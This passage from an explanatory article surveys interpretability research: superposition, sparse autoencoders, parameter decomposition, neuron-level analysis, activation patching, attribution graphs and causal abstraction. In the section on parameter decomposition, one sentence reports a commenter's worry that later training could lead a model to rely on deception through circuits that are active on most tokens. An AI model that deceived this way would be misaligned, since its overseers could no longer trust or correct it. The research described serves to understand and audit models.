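| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
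| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows an error. Features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the activation that feature 2 would produce at 62% strength, so the network misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. Whether this matters depends on sparsity. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about one input in 1,000, so the network can store five features instead of two with few errors. If each appears in 30% of inputs, two or more coincide in 47% of inputs.

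Each neuron in this layer is one coordinate of the plane. The first neuron takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features, so it responds to all of them and looks polysemantic.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a layer with two neurons stores only two features, at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other.

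### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions in superposition, researchers need a way to find those directions. Since 2023 the main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer list of numbers $f$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

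Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $f$ is the amount of it in $x$. In the original design, training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A good autoencoder trained on the pentagon network would have five entries, one per corner, and would use one of them for most inputs. When features 1 and 3 are active together, it would give feature 2, as the network does, because the activation doesn't distinguish this case from feature 2 alone.

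In 2023, Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features. The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons, and increasing a feature's activation changed the model's output in predictable ways. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and again found many interpretable features, some of which seemed relevant to safety.

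### Are these the network's own features?

An autoencoder does not reproduce the activations exactly, and the usual scores understate how much the error matters. One can measure its effect by replacing $x$ with $\hat x$ in the middle of the network and running the later layers. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that the model then usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was a tenth, for a 16-million-entry dictionary that OpenAI trained on GPT-4.

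Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which compares this damage with the damage from wiping out the activations. Suppose the original loss is 2, wiping out the activations raises it to 13, and the autoencoder raises it to 3. The autoencoder then recovers 91% of the loss, although a language model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2. Others in the same discussion accepted this point but still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful.

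The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. One entry in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The Anthropic team saw this as a way to choose how finely to look at the model, but if the entries were the network's own units, researchers could not choose how many there are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, mention a related fault, absorption. Suppose one entry stands for "animal" and another for "elephant". The loss penalizes every active entry, so training favors building the animal direction into the elephant entry and activating the animal entry only for other animals.

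A single dictionary may be impossible even in principle. Bushnaq imagines a model with directions $f_i$ for a thousand animals, all within a fifty-dimensional space spanned by directions $f'_j$ for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, so they read the elephant direction. Others read furriness, for instance to infer that someone with allergies might have problems. The same activation is a sum over animals and also a sum over attributes:

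$$a(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}c_i(x)\,f_i=\sum_{j=1}^{50}c'_j(x)\,f'_j.$$

Putting both sums into one dictionary would give twice the activation, so the dictionary can't contain all 1,050 features with the values that the circuits use. With only the animals in the dictionary, any circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections, while with only the attributes, a circuit for facts about elephants has fifty connections. A commenter objected that the attributes are the real base units, because an elephant in this model is just a bundle of attributes. Bushnaq answered that some bundles are special because circuits read them, and that a diagram drawn only in attributes would make those circuits very hard to recognise.

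A method for finding what a network has learned should find little in a network that has learned nothing. But sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis indicated brain activity related to emotions. Some features in trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish them from features that don't. One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves.

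Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in practical tests. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests on out-of-distribution prompts, and it scaled back its work on the method. *Methodological disaster zone* cites a similar result from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, where sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. This evidence is indirect, because the correct parts of a network may not make the best detectors.

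Directions may be the wrong kind of part. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when summed, steer towards an unrelated one. Neither should happen if a vector's direction represents one concept and its length represents the intensity of that concept. Hewitt optimised these vectors to have these effects, so they may not resemble anything the model produces by itself, but they show that later layers can treat the same direction in different ways.

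### Dividing the weights

In the animal example, Bushnaq's remedy is to start from the circuits by splitting the weights into simple pieces, then seeing which directions each piece reads and writes. This would find both the animals and the attributes. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting the weights into components that add up to the original parameters and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Their method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tried to fix both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*.

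The latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first that researchers have applied to a whole language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used it on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, with a correction term for whatever is left over:

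$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

For an incoming vector $h$, a subcomponent outputs $(V_c\cdot h)\,U_c$. It multiplies $U_c$ by the amount of $V_c$ in $h$, so it outputs zero when $h$ is perpendicular to $V_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

The difficulty is establishing which subcomponents the network needs for a given input. VPD multiplies each subcomponent $U_cV_c^\top$ by a number $m_c$, giving the sum $\sum_c m_c U_cV_c^\top$. If $m_c$ stays close to 1 for the important subcomponents, the output should stay the same for any combination of values from 0 to 1 on the others.

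Unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination because their effects can cancel. Suppose one subcomponent pushes a logit up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit, so neither is unimportant. With 20 unimportant subcomponents, there are more than a million subsets to check, even before considering partial removal. The previous version tried random combinations, whereas VPD searches for the ones that change the network's output most.

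Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict an MLP's output from its input. VPD gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts, split features less, and produced parts that were about as interpretable. It also works on attention, where the parts it finds often span several heads. For example, one pair of subcomponents detects the word "it" together with certain forms of "to be". They also edited the model's parameters by hand to change its predictions about emotions, the kind of test Olah and colleagues had asked for in "Zoom In".

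VPD assumes that the network uses only some of its parts on each input. When the team announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter worried that the most important circuits might be active on a large share of tokens, for instance if later training led a model to rely on deception. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find such circuits. VPD captured attention to the previous token with two subcomponents, both in use at almost every position. But the researcher conceded that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were active everywhere.

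Another approach is to train a network that is easy to take apart. In November 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks they pruned away the parts the model didn't need, and the remaining circuits were often small enough to read. Sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An ordinary network may also solve the same task differently. The clock and pizza networks used different algorithms even though their designs differed much less.

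### The return to neurons

Other researchers went back to neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies should have compared sparse autoencoder features with the neurons inside an MLP, not with the entries of its output vector. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that individual output entries lack.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output entries. With a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, they found about 200 neurons that reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form while the rest stayed at their average values. This circuit was as compact as those from sparse autoencoders and required no second network.

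In October 2026, Cammarata, a co-author of "Zoom In" who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued much more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the examples that persuaded it of superposition. "Zoom In" showed a car feature that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share.

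Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller ones used coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that a network short of neurons mixes unrelated concepts. This is better evidence than the reinterpretation of old examples because it tests a prediction on which the two explanations differ.

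In language models, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

Part of the gap comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and counts it as one job that developed over time, where an earlier researcher might have recorded two unrelated jobs. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on where the threshold for a single job is set and is only a rough guide.

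In November, a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at every step raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than any others.

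They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. One neuron, for example, fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about inequality of wealth. A second model, given only the description, then had to predict the neuron's behaviour:

- It judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out.
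- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token. Putting these estimates in place of the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, as a share of what was repairable.
- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The last test is the hardest to pass with a vague description, because the text has to work on the actual network.

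### How much do the neuron studies settle?

Several established researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the lead author of the modular addition study, found it interesting but didn't think it changed much overall. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. That figure is compatible with the 90%, because one can know roughly what most neurons respond to and still not meet the standard Hilton proposed in "AlgZoo", which is being able to deduce what the network will do.

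The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) made a more specific challenge in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The Goodfire sparsity figure came from one model, so inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so larger models needed more neurons per token.

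| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The difficulty of explaining a single prediction depends on the number of neurons rather than their share, and 286,000 readable neurons are still a lot. inneratom-ai also notes that the Goodfire team left untouched one expert that is active on every token. When that expert is included, the team's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, although a better ranking lowers this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity arose because the router had already sorted the tokens.

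The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that interpretability researchers originally wanted to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text provides little evidence about such behaviour, because a 2.9% rise in loss could be concentrated in rare inputs where the weak activations matter most.

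Other work supports a narrower version of the claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, but also when it concerns the evangelist John. It would look clearly polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts usually involved many neurons, but the neurons mostly stood for related concepts.

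In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also tried neurons on practical tasks. They report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons were about as good as trained methods.

Even if neurons are readable, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLPs, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. Linsefors, who also worked on VPD, adds that VPD found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. If the MLPs used superposition to fit in extra mechanisms, one would expect more subcomponents.

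Superposition in the residual stream would still make weights hard to read. In the pentagon, a component that writes feature 1 and a component that reads feature 2 have a connection of strength 0.31, even if the two features are unrelated. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies such accidental connections in a one-layer transformer. It scores each weight by how much it affects the output and whether this effect helps the model, because an analyst who reads the weights alone could mistake a large accidental one for part of a circuit. Different parts of a transformer may therefore need different units. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts small groups of dimensions for the residual stream, neurons for the MLPs, which are already fairly sparse, and parameter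 decomposition for attention.

### A criterion other than legibility

Much of the case for neurons, like the earlier case for sparse autoencoders, depends on whether a person or a language model can describe a part in a few words. This test is not enough on its own, because explanations of random networks can pass it.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate from data, with stated alternatives and a measure of uncertainty. Researchers then have to ask whether the data could single out one explanation even in principle, which statisticians call identifiability. In the pentagon, the activation alone cannot distinguish features 1 and 3 from a weak feature 2, and no amount of further activation data from that input would help. Intervening on the features themselves would help, but researchers would first have to know what the features are.

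VPD comes closest to a definition that doesn't mention people: the right parts are simple, few are needed on each input, and the rest can be removed in any combination. But the inputs come from a particular data set, and the researcher decides how to weigh simplicity against using few parts. Different choices could give different parts. A theory would have to specify the right data and measure of simplicity, and derive them from something other than convenience.

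*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) suggests defining circuits as the things that gradient descent selects together. The essay presents this idea as incomplete and finds that its predictions depend heavily on exactly how a circuit is defined. Researchers who work with the Bayesian posterior have a related proposal, which groups components by their susceptibilities, or how they respond to small changes in the data.

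## How are mechanisms traced and checked in large models?

After dividing a network into parts, researchers still have to find out which parts produce a given prediction and how those parts affect one another. Nanda and colleagues could read much of this from the weights of a one-layer network. In a large language model, researchers mostly run the model on chosen prompts, alter something inside it and see how the output changes.

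### The induction circuit

Language models are good at continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the text is "Zora Quill sat down. Then Zora", and each name is a single token. A model that has never seen this name before can still predict "Quill", because "Quill" followed "Zora" the first time. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues traced this ability in two-layer transformers to a pair of attention heads:

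1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the residual stream. The vector at "Quill" then also contains the information that the preceding token was "Zora".
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Zora" attends to positions whose preceding token was "Zora". It finds "Quill" there and raises the logit for "Quill".

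The induction head can find the right position only because its key matrix $W_K$ reads what the previous-token head wrote. A 2022 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* examines the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt without changes to its weights.

### Removing and replacing components

The simplest test is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. In an idealised version of the circuit above, ablating either head would stop the model from predicting "Quill". But ablation removes everything the component was doing, so it doesn't show whether a head matters because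 it carries the answer or because later layers use it to recognise that the text is in English.

Activation patching, which inserts values from a run on another prompt, narrows this down if the two prompts differ in only one respect. Suppose the second prompt is "Mira Quill sat down. Then Zora". "Quill" now follows "Mira", so the induction head finds no match and the model is not particularly likely to predict "Quill". The researcher then copies the previous-token head's output at "Quill" from the original run into this one. The vector at "Quill" again contains the information that the preceding token is "Zora", so the induction head finds its match and the model predicts "Quill" again.

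The choice of second prompt determines what patching can find. If the second prompt is "Zora Marsh sat down. Then Zora", the previous-token head copies "Zora" in both runs. Patching that head changes nothing, even though the circuit can't work without it. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence locates those that deal with the language.

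The direction of patching matters too. Inserting original activations into the altered run tests whether they are enough to restore a behaviour. Inserting altered activations into the original run tests whether the behaviour depends on them. Suppose that components A and B both feed a third component, which produces the answer:

| The third component needs | Restore A in the altered run | Spoil A in the original run |
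|---|---|---|
| both A and B | No change | The answer is lost |
| either A or B | The answer returns | No change |

A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss real parts of the circuit.

Patching an activation normally affects everything downstream, so the result doesn't show which route the effect took. Path patching changes the input to only one later component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as patching the edges of the network's computational graph. In the example, the researcher would give the altered previous-token output only to the induction head. If the effect is as large as before, it runs through that head. In 2023 Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".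 Name mover heads copy a name into the prediction, and S-inhibition heads in earlier layers steer them away from "John", the repeated name.

Direct logit attribution requires no intervention at all. The final residual vector is a sum, so apart from the last rescaling step the logit for a token $y$ splits into one term per component:

$$\text{logit}_y = u_y\cdot e + \sum_i u_y\cdot c_i,$$

where $e$ is the embedding at the last position, $c_i$ is what component $i$ added there, and $u_y$ is the row of the output matrix that belongs to $y$. The induction head has a large positive term for "Quill". The previous-token head has a term near zero, because it did its work at an earlier position. Direct logit attribution thus finds the components that write the answer and misses those that the writers depend on.

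### When one measurement misleads

Ablation often understates what a component does, because models often have backup components. When researchers ablate a name mover head, a backup head that was previously doing little starts to copy the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. The component's effect is usually still detectable.

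The result also depends on the replacement value. An early form of patching corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings. Zhang and Nanda, whom Heimersheim and Nanda cite, found that the model could still recover the correct answer with slightly less noise than in the original study. Replacing activations with zeros or averages can put a network into states that no real text would produce. This is partly why Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activations from a second prompt, which tend to stay closer to what the network normally encounters.

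Separate measurements can also be consistent with more than one explanation of how components work together. Suppose that head A outputs $a$, head B outputs $b$, and B normally copies A, so that $b=a$. Both are 0 on the original prompt. The final logit could be $a+b$ or $a+b+a(b-a)$. If the researcher sets A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both mechanisms give 2. If the researcher sets B to 3 and leaves A at 0, both give 3. The researcher can distinguish them only by setting both heads at once. With A at 1 and B at 3, for example, the first mechanism gives 4 and the second gives 6.

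In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much single patches can miss. They considered every mechanism that is a cubic polynomial in the heads' outputs, with linear connections between the heads. For two heads, these mechanisms form a ten-dimensional space, and single patches leave three dimensions (30%) undetermined. For five heads, they leave 40 of 56 dimensions (71.4%) undetermined.

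Kadu and colleagues also studied real connections, in 185 runs on three language models. Single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic mechanisms, though often only weakly. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites at once. They then tested GPT-2's name circuit directly by changing an S-inhibition head, holding a name mover's output fixed and measuring whether that output still had the same effect on the logits. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, so for this pair the single measurement still held well after the S-inhibition head changed. They call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

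### Attribution graphs

Patching features one by one is impractical in a model with millions of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way to draw the main steps behind a single prediction in one graph. They first train a readable substitute for the MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

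$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero, and a penalty during training keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features.

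A model that runs on these features in place of its MLPs is called a replacement model. A replacement with 10 million features, built for an 18-layer research model, had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident, and prompts that the original got wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They add the difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, but it does so by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. With those values held fixed, the input to each feature $t$ becomes a simple sum over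 earlier features, tokens and errors:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Each term is one arrow in the graph. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a pruning step removes the nodes that hardly affect the output. With the usual settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They sorted the features by hand into groups with similar roles. Arrows lead from "Dallas" to a group of features for Texas, and from there to features that promote the output "Austin". Arrows also lead from "capital" to features that promote the name of some capital, and these feed into "Austin" too. The model thus gets from Dallas to Texas, then combines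 Texas with "capital" to reach Austin. It also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the Texas step, since a model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would be unlikely to name California's capital after this change.

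When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum and another computes the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but using the final digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments supported the separation into two paths, but the graph did not predict every answer.

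### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The error nodes in a graph show how much of the model's computation the graph misses. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started at error nodes. The same graph scored 80% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained steps.

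Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also don't explain why a head attends to one position rather than another. In the induction circuit, that is most of what needs explaining. A graph would show information moving from "Quill" to the output, but not why the head attended to "Quill". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of interactions between features.

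The replacement may also compute the same output differently from the original model. When it completes an analogy between capitals and countries, features for Copenhagen activate features for Denmark. In a version with a separate transcoder for each layer, the two groups then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapses the Copenhagen features into a single early step, which makes the graph easier to read but hides this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the corrected replacement and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Graphs are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing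 circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library that lets outside researchers do the same with open-weights models.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Patching and attribution graphs suggest mechanisms, but they don't define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Causal abstraction does. Geiger and colleagues start with an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of network parts, along with a function that translates the activations of those parts into a value of the variable. Parts with no role in the algorithm remain unassigned. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

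$$\tau(\mathcal N_i)=\mathcal A_{\omega(i)}$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then uses $\tau$ to translate its state into values of the algorithm's variables. On the right, the researcher first translates the intervention, using $\omega$, and then applies it to the algorithm. Both routes have to give the same result.

Researchers usually test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions, which make matching changes to both. For example, a researcher might suspect that a network adds three numbers in two steps, $S=x+y$ and then $T=S+z$, and that one group of neurons holds $S$. The base input is 1, 2, 3, so $S$ is 3 and the answer is 6. The source input is 4, 5, 9, so $S$ is 9. Replacing $S$ with 9 in the algorithm's base run gives $9+3=12$. The researcher then copies the neurons' activations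 from the source run into the network's base run and checks whether the network also outputs 12.

| What the neurons really hold | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x$ | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $x+y$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $y+z$ | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| $x+y+z$ | 18 |

A single swap can give the predicted output even if the neurons hold a different quantity. If the source had been 4, 5, 6, swapping neurons that hold $y+z$ would also have produced 12. Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

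The value of $S$ may also be spread over many neurons that hold other information. Researchers can then rotate the activations into new coordinates and swap some of those. Distributed alignment search trains the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues used it on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The network's weights looked uninformative, but after a suitable rotation the network matched an algorithm that checks each pair for equality and then compares the results.

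### Several explanations can pass

A high score means less if rival explanations can score just as well. Before the dead-salmon paper, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such rivals in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first".

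They first searched for circuits by running each candidate with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways consistent with their activations. They then started from two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, with 159 different placements in total.

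As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

One reply is that an explanation is useful if it predicts what the network will do and how to change it, even if another explanation does so equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided that researchers say what the explanation is for. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what will happen outside the tested conditions, where two equally good explanations may lead to different predictions.

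Another reply is that XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so few cases could rule out a wrong explanation. The experiments give this some support, because the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained the same network on several logic gates at once, though only up to four gates. Large language models handle much more varied tasks, which might rule out many more rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show that it does. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments. They think stricter criteria could help, such as requiring researchers to show by experiment that the parts they left out don't matter.

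### Flexible maps can match almost anything

In the networks of Méloux and colleagues, many explanations fitted a network that could at least do the task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* goes further and proves that almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it, if the researcher may use an arbitrary reversible map in place of a rotation. The theorem makes several assumptions:

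- The possible inputs can be listed, as pieces of text can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, as does the algorithm.

Roughly, if a layer's activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can recover that input, compute what the algorithm would do and find activations that produce the right output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

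Such maps can also be learned in practice, even for networks that break the last assumption. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised language models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with two names, as did some models early in training that had not yet learned the task. As with the dead salmon, a perfect score here is not evidence of a mechanism.

The most common defence is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search originally did. On one model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as expected if the scores measured something the model had learned. But their scores sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. Allowing only linear maps could also hide a real mechanism if the network stores a variable non-linearly, and no theory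 rules this out.

Testing on new data is a better check. The non-linear map failed on sentences with names that were absent from its training data, because it had largely learned facts about particular names. The maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed the problem. A convincing test has to vary whatever the map could have memorised, and it helps to run the same procedure on an untrained network.

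### Scoring an explanation by a proof

All these tests sample only some interventions and inputs. Compact proofs, which Wu and colleagues used to judge the rival accounts of group operations, are more demanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program $V(\theta,E)$ that takes the network's weights $\theta$ and the explanation $E$ and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. With a good explanation, this bound should be close to the true accuracy and take little compute to calculate.

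To show understanding, a proof about a network's accuracy must be short as well as give a tight bound, because running the network on every input and counting the errors gives a perfect bound without any understanding. Suppose the network has to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$ inputs, almost 17 million. Someone who knows that an attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it can check how strongly each number attracts attention and whether the head copies it correctly, which takes far fewer steps. The proof still covers every input, so an explanation can't pass by luck.

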